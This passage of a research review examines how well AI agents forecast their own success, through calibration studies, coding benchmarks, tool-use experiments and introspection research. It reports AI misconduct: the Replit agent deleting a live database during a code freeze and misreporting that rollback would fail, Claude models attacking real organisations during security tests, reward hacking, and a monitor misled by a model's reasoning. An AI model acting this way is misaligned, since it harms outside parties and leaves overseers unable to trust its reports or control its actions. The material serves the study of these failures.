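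Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts had any bearing on the decisions. For each level of winnings $w$, they looked for the cut-off $p_T(w)$ that best separated the forecasts on accepted contracts from those on declined ones. The cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. At the cut-off, a rational agent should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1) + \bigl(1-p_T(w)\bigr)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

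where $u(w)$ is the value that the model places on having won $w$ dollars. Suppose a model with no winnings accepts only when its forecast is above 70%. Setting $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$ gives $0.7 + 0.3\,u(-1) = 0$, so $u(-1)$ is about −2.3. For this model, losing a dollar is more than twice as bad as winning one is good. All the tested models were risk-averse in this sense, which is why a small drop in confidence could make a model decline many more contracts.

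The decisions were therefore roughly rational given the forecasts, but this is limited evidence that the forecasts drive behaviour. Each model gave its forecast and its decision in the same short reply, so it may have just made the decision match the forecast. A low cut-off will also fit the decisions of any model that accepts nearly everything, whatever its forecasts.

### Estimates after every tool call

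The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. Five OpenAI and five Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls per task. They estimated their chance of success after every call and again after submitting the fix. The researchers told them in the prompt that the evaluation measured the accuracy of these estimates, not whether the fix worked.

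All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as an agent got to know its task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call for only four of the ten models, all four of them from OpenAI.

Among the Sonnet models, AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence grew quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so the gap in confidence between the two groups widened and then narrowed. An early estimate would have been more useful than one near the end to someone deciding whether to step in. Several Sonnet models recovered much of the lost AUROC when they reflected on the fix they had submitted.

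Four of the ten models had reasoning turned on, and they did no better than the other six on overconfidence or discrimination. Some did worse. The researchers had thought that training in reasoning would encourage a model to correct its course and judge its chances well.

### Before, during and after the same patch

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, with changes averaging 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted them. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success, first from the task and existing code alone, then when the attempt was a quarter, half and three quarters complete, and finally after seeing the finished patch. This agent could read files but not run the tests. The study therefore measures how well a model predicts the success of another copy of itself, with no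 memory of doing the work.

| Model | Actual success | Forecast before work | Forecast after seeing patch | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

On average, every set of forecasts was at least 34 percentage points too high. The forecasts Gemini made before starting work were so close to 100% that they barely differed from task to task.

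The agents' forecasts also discriminated poorly between successes and failures, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 for forecasts made before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 for those made after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. All four intervals include 0.5, so neither agent was clearly better than chance at either point.

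All three models' forecasts had a higher AUROC before the work than after it, even though the agent that saw the patch had more information. None of the differences is statistically significant, and if the patch made no difference, all three models would show this order by chance about one time in eight. Still, Kaddour and colleagues plausibly suggest that a patch draws attention to whether the code looks right and away from how hard the task is.

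In one example, the task was to add a new option for showing pages in dark mode to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, that the programmer would have to know the exact name of a setting inside Chromium, the software underneath the browser. The agent raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a patch whose logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

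The agents' confidence fell as they worked. Three quarters of the way through an attempt, the average estimated chance of success was 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 17% for Claude Opus 4.5, which is below Claude's actual success rate. But the drop was almost no help in predicting which attempts would succeed, because confidence fell about equally on successes and failures. For Claude, it fell slightly further on the successes. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work.

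This fall in confidence contrasts with the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, in which the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident. The difference may be due to the set-ups. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, an agent reported on its own work in the same conversation, whereas here a separate agent read an unfinished attempt and was told, among other things, to look for signs of confusion. The late change in Claude's confidence did not help to identify the failures in either experiment.

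Favouring their own work can't be the main reason models overrate patches. Kaddour and colleagues also tested this on a sample of 25 tasks, and the judges were overconfident in every pairing. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

### Asking for bugs

Changing the instructions reduced the overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues told the agent to look for problems in the finished patch, such as unusual inputs that the code would mishandle, before estimating the chance of success. The ordinary review asked it to judge whether the patch was correct. With the new instructions, the average estimate fell to about 61% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. These estimates are still far above the actual success rates, but ECE fell for every model, for example from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The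 new review cost 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for the ordinary one.

Another failed patch was for a task that required search results in the book catalogue Open Library to include an extra identifier. The patch made a one-line change, adding the identifier to a list of fields. The ordinary reviewer found this consistent with the surrounding code and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the later code, saw that it would drop the field from the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

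A lower average can come about in two ways. The prompt may take the same amount off every estimate, which improves calibration when all the estimates are too high but leaves their order unchanged. Or it may take more off the estimates for bad patches, which also improves discrimination. Kaddour and colleagues compared the drop on successful and failed patches:

| Model | Drop on successful patches | Drop on failed patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding |
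|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The prompt simply lowered all of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates. It seems to have helped Gemini and Claude find evidence of which patches were bad, as in the Open Library case, but with so few tasks, neither difference is statistically significant.

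*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training in text-based games cut an agent's average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, while the success rate was 0.057. Much of the improvement in expected calibration error (ECE) came from the agent learning that success was rare rather than learning to recognise when it was likely.

### What Platt scaling can and cannot repair

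Anyone with a record of past estimates and outcomes can make the uniform correction without a new prompt. The standard method is Platt scaling, which passes each stated confidence $s$ through an S-shaped curve:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}}$$

The result $q$ is the corrected forecast. The numbers $a$ and $b$ are the same for every task, with values that make the corrected forecasts fit past outcomes as closely as possible. If a model has forecast a 90% chance of success on many tasks and solved only a third of them, the curve will change its next 90% forecast to about 33%.

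Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. The 0.01 was probably measured on the same tasks used to fit the scaling, and the error would probably be larger on new tasks. Even someone who knew the model's exact long-run success rate would miss its rate on 100 new tasks by about four percentage points on average, through chance alone.

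Platt scaling can't improve AUROC. As long as $a$ is positive, it keeps forecasts in the same order, so a failed patch that ranked above a successful one still does. When AUROC is only 0.58, the best-fitting curve is nearly flat. If the estimates for successful and failed patches follow bell curves of equal width, about two thirds of the corrected forecasts will lie between 29% and 42%, which is close to forecasting 35% every time.

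As with GPT-4.1 in the contract model, outsiders can use past results to stop the losses from overconfidence, but rescaling the forecasts can't make them better at telling good patches from bad ones. If a good patch earns a dollar and a bad one loses a dollar, submitting all of GPT-5.2-Codex's patches would lose an average of 30 cents per patch. With the corrected forecasts, only one or two patches in a hundred would have at least a 50% predicted chance of success, so the agent would submit almost nothing and roughly break even. Perfect selection would earn 35 cents per task.

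In practice, an agent's stated confidence is often useful for ranking tasks by how likely it is to succeed. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence helped order tasks but was too high to read as a probability without recalibration. Recalibration is much more useful when a model already ranks its tasks well.

### What richer records can add

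Outsiders can do more to correct a model's forecasts if they record the tasks as well as the model's confidence and the outcomes. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, finds the 50 most similar to the current task, and calculates the share the model got right. The model then reads a summary of these cases, including lessons it wrote after each result, and gives a new estimate. The final forecast is the average of that share and the new estimate.

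On AppWorld, where agents carry out everyday jobs in simulated apps, this raised the average AUROC of four models from 0.72 to 0.86. On SWE-bench Verified the gains were smaller, between 0.002 and 0.08. The method works only if someone else grades the past tasks. When the models graded themselves, the record was worse than one with no results, because a model's own grades are wrong on the same tasks where it is confident and mistaken.

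Other models' results can predict a coding agent's failures better than the agent's own run does. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Assunção, 2026) compared ways to predict which SWE-bench Verified issues an agent would fail. Programs that read part of the agent's run reached an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how often other models failed the same issue reached 0.92. Once Assunção accounted for issue difficulty and model ability, reading the run did not measurably improve the predictions.

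Nobody has a record of other models' attempts at a new task, but the result suggests that a model could forecast its own success far better than it does now by becoming a good judge of difficulty, without any special insight into itself. Forecasts made before the work starts also have a limit. In a smaller trial, Assunção found that the same model often solves an issue on one run and fails it on another, so even a model with perfect self-knowledge could not tell at the start which outcome a particular run would have.

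### Models of mid and late 2026

Stated confidence in more recent models is less uniformly inflated. Zhang and colleagues measured it on two coding benchmarks before applying their method:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified: solved | AUROC | ECE | LiveCodeBench: solved | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 71% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58% | 0.83 | 0.18 | 89% | 0.59 | 0.11 |
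| Qwen3.5 397B | 40% | 0.76 | 0.14 | 81% | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 0.79 | 0.11 | 85% | 0.79 | 0.06 |

The AUROC scores on SWE-bench Verified are well above those Kaddour and colleagues reported, but the tests aren't equivalent. Each model here wrote its fix in a single call rather than over dozens of steps, and SWE-bench Verified contains more easy issues, which makes the ranking easier.

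Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested newer models on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from scratch, given only the finished program and its documentation. Afterward, each agent estimated its own score from 0 to 100, which the researchers compared with the percentage of hidden tests its program passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed 65% and 61% of the tests on average and overrated themselves by about 20 points. Their self-scores were only weakly related to how well they did on individual tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, and gave several programs scores in the mid-90s when they passed fewer than half of the tests.

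Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. Its actual score was 97%, so its self-scores were mostly in the mid-80s or lower. Opus 4.8's self-scores also averaged about 85. The two tests used different prompts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the error changed direction because the work improved while the self-scores stayed about the same. On the PHP interpreter, one of the hardest programs, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both recognised that things had gone badly but still guessed scores of around 70%. The true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

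A similar shift towards caution appears outside coding. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026), customer-service agents had to end every message with a tag for the stage they had reached, from gathering information to completed. GPT-5.5 was nearly always right before it acted and usually at the end, but mid-task it was right only about a tenth of the time or less, mostly because it reported a stage it had already passed. GPT-6 Astra was right at every mid-task check once the researchers ignored a formatting fault, but at only 48% of the checks after the task was complete, where all its errors reported finished work as still at an earlier stage. Claude Opus 5 showed the same pattern less sharply. Some of these cases were transfers to a human, which an agent might reasonably not regard as completed.

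Models still trust finished code too much. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), models reviewed patches that 35 coding agents had written for 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the failed patches, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini accepted about 66%. Among failed patches for the same issue, the reviewers were more likely to accept those from stronger agents. As agents improve, their remaining failures may therefore be harder for a reviewing model to catch.

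### Whether capability brings self-knowledge

Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by their average score on four general benchmarks. Among the GPT and Llama models, neither overconfidence nor AUROC on the BigCodeBench tasks followed this ranking. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up the ranking and AUROC tended to rise, but most Claude models still had lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models.

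A shrinking gap between confidence and success rate is weak evidence that a model's self-knowledge has improved. A model that always says 95% is 45 points overconfident when it solves half of its tasks and only 15 points overconfident when it solves 80%, even if its self-knowledge hasn't changed. Its AUROC would be 0.5 in both cases, so the rise in AUROC is the more interesting part of the Claude result.

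In the newer data, Gemini 3.5 Flash solves far more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its ECE is lower on both benchmarks in the table above. But its AUROC is higher on SWE-bench Verified and lower on LiveCodeBench, so whether the newer model is better at distinguishing the tasks it will solve from those it will fail depends on the benchmark.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examined a broader kind of self-knowledge: whether models can predict their own behaviour on various evaluations. Frontier models were not detectably better at this than small ones. They were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, and their predictions matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. If the same holds for coding, a more capable model might forecast its success better because it understands the tasks better, but it would still miss its own particular weaknesses.

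At least one recent model does seem good at a related skill, recognising that a task is impossible for anyone. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) altered command-line tasks so that nobody could complete them, for example by asking for eleven lost records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 cases. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) also found GPT-5.5 better than most models at separating solvable tasks from infeasible ones, although it did not have the highest success rate. But while an agent can discover that a file is missing by looking for it, it cannot learn from its surroundings that a feasible task is beyond its skill.

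### How people compare

People are overconfident too, so the models' errors may be no worse than a human's. The closest comparison is *Quantifying uncert-AInty*, a 2025 study by the psychologist Trent Cash and colleagues. Barkan and colleagues report that people and language models in the study rated their confidence before and after answering trivia questions and interpreting hand-drawn pictures. The models usually judged their own accuracy about as well as the people did, or better, and the models' AUROC scores were similar to those in the coding experiments. Many models became more overconfident after answering, much as the Claude Sonnet models did during long tasks.

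*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Psychologists have long seen the same pattern in people. It arises whenever confidence changes less than the success rate does. Claude Opus 5 tends to underrate nearly perfect programs and give itself around 70% for a very bad one, which would fit this pattern.

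None of this shows how a model compares with a professional programmer. Barkan and colleagues had no human forecasts for their tasks, because paying people to work through hundreds of long software problems would have cost far more than paying them to take a trivia quiz. The average person is also a low standard. Research on forecasting suggests that most people are poorly calibrated but that a small minority are quite good, and an employer would want someone from that minority to work unsupervised on a live system.

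## Overconfidence in agents that use tools

A model that answers from memory only has to judge its own reasoning. A model that searches the web, runs code or queries a database must also judge whether the tool is reliable and whether the result answers the question. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of being right on each of these three judgments, it will be right on all of them only 73% of the time, but an agent that considers only its own reasoning will still report 90% confidence.

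### Where misjudgements enter a tool call

Mao (2026), in *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?*, describes tool use as a repeating cycle in which the agent thinks, acts by calling a tool, and observes the result. Suppose someone asks an agent who chairs a certain company. It can go wrong at six points:

1. It decides what it needs to look up. It may trust an outdated memory and not search at all.
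2. It chooses a tool, and may pick a general web search when the official company register would settle the matter.
3. It writes the request, and may enter the name of a different company or a search option that doesn't exist.
4. The tool runs. The agent has no part in this, but it has to judge how far to trust the output, and the register may be months out of date.
5. It reads the result, and may take an old article for a current one.
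6. It puts together an answer and stops, perhaps before any page has confirmed the name.

Apart from the tool's own faults, these match the kinds of failure that Cemri and colleagues found in earlier work, which Mao cites. Mistakes also carry into later steps. For example, an agent that looks up the wrong company gets a clean, official-looking record of that company's chair, which may make the agent more confident in its answer. The probabilities that a language model assigns to its own words don't protect against this, because another program wrote the tool's output.

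One bad step can therefore ruin a run even if the agent was rightly confident about every other step. For this reason, *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores a run in three ways, by its last, average and lowest confidence. If an agent is 95% confident on 19 steps and 10% confident on one in the middle, the last score is 95% and the average is 91%. Only the lowest score, 10%, reveals the weak step, and it would miss the step if the agent hadn't noticed the weakness.

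### Web search and code interpreters

The kind of tool seems to matter. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared evidence tools, which fetch outside information (here, web search), with verification tools, which run something and return a definite result (here, a Python interpreter). The researchers tested three versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The first answered from memory, the second had the tool and instructions for using it, and the third had also been trained to use the tool well through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

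The search versions answered factual questions from two datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, while the code versions solved competition mathematics problems. The researchers then took the questions that all three versions got wrong and measured each version's average confidence on them:

| Test | Tool | Accuracy, no tool | Accuracy, trained with tool | Confidence when wrong: no tool | With tool | Trained with tool |
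|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% | 43.1% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% | 27.4% | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% | 18.2% | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% | 19.8% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% | 77.0% | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. Both differences between the version without a tool and the trained version were statistically significant.

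Still, the code version reported almost 90% confidence in its wrong answers, so the interpreter reduced the overconfidence but left much of it in place. Confidence on wrong answers is also only part of calibration. On Natural Questions, search made the agent more confident when it was wrong, but it also nearly tripled accuracy, so the average gap between confidence and success rate probably narrowed, from about 0.7 to 0.53.

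Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often crashes or returns an error message, which signals that something is wrong. A search engine nearly always returns pages, whether or not they are accurate or relevant. The researchers suggest that the agent treats searching as sufficient checking, and mistakes pages that share words with the question for pages that support its answer.

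The results fit this explanation. When the researchers told the untrained model to use code, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63% to 49%. Its confidence in wrong answers also fell, as would be expected if the output showed that its programs had failed. But the search agent answered factual questions while the code agent did mathematics, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject.

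Running code does not always prevent overconfidence either. A program can run without an error and still do the wrong thing. The coding agents in Barkan and colleagues' long tasks could run commands, but all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

### A reward for accurate confidence

The usual reward for training a search agent depends on whether the answer is right, so the model loses nothing by always sounding certain. Xuan and colleagues had agents state a confidence with each answer and tried rewards that depended on both. The simplest subtracts a Brier penalty. If $q$ is the stated confidence and $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

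$$R = o - \lambda\,(q-o)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives a method that Damani and colleagues had developed for models without tools. Its weakness is that a right answer with zero confidence earns 0, and so does a wrong answer with zero confidence. An agent that has a chance $p$ of being right, and reports it honestly, earns $p^2$ on average. For a hard question with $p = 0.2$ that is only 0.04, barely more than it would get for writing nonsense and stating zero confidence.

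The researchers' own version, the margin-separated calibration reward, keeps right and wrong answers apart:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer now gets a reward of at least 1, and a wrong one gets at most 0. If both weights, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, are 1, an honest agent averages $p + p^2$, which is 0.24 for the hard question, so trying is worthwhile. The agent also still does better by being honest. With a 40% chance of being right, it averages 0.56 if it states 40% and 0.31 if it states 90%. But honesty is best only when the weights are equal. If $\beta_1$ were twice $\beta_2$, the same agent would do best by stating 57%.

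The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions, which was part of its training data, and on SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions that was not:

| Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA-verified: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 34.8% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Brier, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 | 21.2% | 0.03 | 0.98 |
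| Brier, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.31 | 0.68 | 35.8% | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 36.6% | 0.19 | 0.76 |

The full Brier penalty produced almost perfect self-knowledge scores but halved the number of right answers on Natural Questions. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model earned the reward without doing what the designers wanted. If a model gives up on every doubtful question and reports zero confidence, its failures become very easy to predict, so anyone who tested only self-knowledge would rank this agent first.

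With the margin-separated reward, accuracy stayed about the same and calibration still improved a good deal. The two other models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on SimpleQA-verified. ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.11 and from 0.44 to 0.15, while accuracy changed by less than half a point. AUROC also rose, so the training did more than scale down every confidence figure. The agents had trained on a stored copy of Wikipedia from 2018, but the improvement in calibration persisted when they used live web search.

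The same reward helped the mathematics agent less. Its ECE fell but stayed above 0.5 on both sets of AIME problems, so after training, the agent with the interpreter was worse calibrated than the agents with search. How hard the problems are for a model may matter more than the kind of tool it has. The study tested models far smaller than leading ones on questions with short, checkable answers, so it does not show whether a frontier model writing a long research report would have the same difference between tools.

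### Predicting failure from the whole run

Someone who runs an agent can also ignore its stated confidence and look for signs of trouble in how it worked. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each, so a long task leaves thousands of these probabilities behind. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, condense them into 48 numbers of four kinds:

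- how confidence changes from step to step, including sudden drops and reversals
- how much it fluctuates within a step
- how high and how steady it is in the first and last steps
- how many steps the run has and how long they are

A logistic model then turns these numbers into a chance of success. It uses the same S-shaped curve as Platt scaling, with 48 inputs instead of one, and learns its weights from past runs with known outcomes. A reduced version drops the inputs that add little. The researchers chose a simple model because agent runs are expensive to collect. With 100 to 400 examples, it had lower average error than neural networks and varied much less from one sample to the next.

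They tested the method on eight benchmarks, including factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions:

| Forecast based on | SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC | GPQA: ECE | AUROC | HLE: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Last step's token probabilities, rescaled | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
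| Whole run, reduced version | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.64 |

ECE on HLE improved greatly, but AUROC hardly changed. As with the agent trained on text-based games, most of the gain must have come from learning how rare success is. The GPQA results are better evidence for the method, because reading the whole run raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.71, although many failed runs still scored higher than successful ones.

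Across the benchmarks, the most informative feature usually came from the first or last step, and on GPQA these steps dominated. On SimpleQA the useful signals were spread more evenly, perhaps because a run can fail while searching, combining results or writing the conclusion. But a final step that only submits the answer can be misleading. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), which looks for signs of success in a model's internal activity and uses the 48-feature method as a baseline, excludes such steps because their probabilities mostly reflect that the task is ending.

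A predictor trained on one kind of task can rank runs on another by their chance of success and still badly misjudge the overall success rate. One trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, ranked HLE runs as well as a predictor trained on HLE itself, but its expected calibration error was 0.50 instead of 0.03. Zhang, Xiong and Wu attribute this gap to the difference between multiple-choice and open-ended reasoning. Since the predictor still ranked the runs well, a simpler explanation is that agents succeed much less often on HLE.

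A predictor trained on seven benchmarks combined was slightly better calibrated on GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools, than one trained on GAIA's own runs (ECE of 0.12 against 0.14). However, the predictor trained on GAIA's runs had the higher AUROC, 0.69 against 0.65.

The method works only for models whose providers release token probabilities, and like other outside corrections, it does not improve the agent's own self-knowledge.

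### Replit's deleted database

Real accidents are harder to interpret than benchmark results because benchmarks have known right answers. An agent that causes harm may have misjudged what it did or where it was, disobeyed an instruction it understood, or deceived someone by saying something it had reason to believe was false. The Replit accident of July 2025 may have involved all three.

The investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had told the agent to pause all code changes, so the deletion looks like disobedience. He also reported that the agent had fabricated reports and user data, which looks like deception, though models also invent data without apparent purpose.

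The agent's most likely misjudgement came afterward, when it told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work (Fortune, 2025). He tried it and recovered the data, and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what was possible. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature that explicitly covers database changes, so the correct answer was not obscure.

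In this case the agent underestimated what could be done and was too confident in saying so. If Lemkin had believed it, a reversible mistake would have become permanent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, but most of the public detail comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The agent's later statement that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of why it acted as it did, for the same reason the PocketOS agent's apology was. A wrong guess about the rollback seems likelier than a lie, but the posts can't rule out either.

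### When Claude attacked real systems

The evidence is much better for Anthropic's own accidents, because the company had full transcripts and could rerun its models from any point in them. The models were taking capture-the-flag tests, in which an agent breaks into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of information. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open, and the models attacked real organisations.

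Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on July 30. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the company's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected. Anthropic then thought the models had attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and withdrew its explanation for the attacks. It now described biased reasoning and recklessness, and conceded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

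In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. The model wrote throughout the incident that it was in a simulation.

Mythos 5 was wrong about where it was running, which is a failure of situational awareness rather than self-knowledge of capability, but the error arose when the model read its tools' output. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each output on its own, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the original attack, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only 1% of its actions, even though it could recognise the signs.

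If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. The researchers reran the model from just before it committed to uploading the package and added evidence that the target was real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it kept acting outside the test about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

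The model's tendency to continue what it was already doing seems to have played a part. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% when given three turns earlier.

Mythos 5 also showed hints of deception, acknowledging possible harm in 27% of its answers when told they were private, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and calls its readings of the model's internal activity inconclusive. But a confident false account can mislead overseers whatever its cause. In a later test, an AI monitor that read the model's reasoning missed this incident because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake.

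An unreleased research model came closer to an honest mistake. It ran experiments to test whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a complete replica. It took 31% of the evidence as a sign that the environment was real, while a separate copy took 66% of the same evidence that way, so its reading was biased too. Unlike Mythos 5, it stopped attacking once it recognised a real company's name. That may have been luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. When the researchers inserted a statement that the environment was real into its reasoning, it stopped every time.

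Claude Opus 4.7 found a company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It had identified the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. When the researchers stopped and questioned it, 75% of its answers claimed that it had permission. When they asked who had given permission, it always acknowledged that nobody had. A notice that access was not permitted cut its rate of action against the company from 69% to 23%, while further evidence that the company was real made no difference. No instruction had marked the company as off limits, so this was more an unchecked assumption about permission than disobedience.

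These findings are Anthropic's own, though the company has given METR wide access to investigate independently. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It correctly recognised that it could no longer complete the task and tried to quit, but the quit command did not work because of another error in the set-up. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outside organisation's machine. The research model's target had also shut down partway through its test. When Anthropic reran that model with a working way to quit, it always gave up within four turns of finding its target gone.

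## What introspection research shows about self-knowledge

An outsider with good records can often predict an agent's success better than the agent can. A model's self-reports would still be useful if the model could draw on information about itself that no outsider has, which researchers call privileged access. This access matters most for failures that records cannot predict, such as when a model solves an issue on one run and fails on the same issue in the next. If the model's internal state differs when it is guessing, a self-report based on that state could warn the user during the run.

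### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues asked models how they would respond in hypothetical situations, then checked the predictions against what the models did. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour, using the same records for both. The first model's predictions were more accurate. The researchers took this as evidence of introspection, which they defined as access to facts about oneself that training data alone cannot supply. But the models struggled to predict long outputs, such as a story, and an agent's work on a software issue is a very long output.

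A model may also predict its own behavior well because it predicts similar models well, and no model is more similar to it than itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by Siyuan Song and colleagues, tested this on 21 open models by comparing each model's answers to questions about language with the probabilities it assigned to text. The study found no advantage for self-knowledge beyond what similarity would explain.

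*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also reports a negative result. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answer. They trained each model on claims about itself and, separately, on claims about the other. Training helped considerably, but the model trained on the other's behaviour did just as well as the one trained on its own. The training had apparently taught facts about a model's habits that any model could learn. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to how they would respond, although the skill does not transfer easily between tasks. Both findings may be right, since the negative results come from open models, some of them small.

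*Masked by Consensus* (2026) is more relevant to whether an agent knows its limits. It tests whether a model's own internal activity predicts the correctness of its answers better than another model's activity does. Models tend to fail the same questions, so a program can predict model A's failures from signs in model B's activity that a question is difficult. A comparison on ordinary questions can therefore hide privileged knowledge that A has about itself. It can also suggest privileged knowledge where there is none. When one model's internal activity did give an advantage, it also better predicted whether other models would be right, so that model probably just understood the questions better. A clean test needs questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

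### How concept injection works

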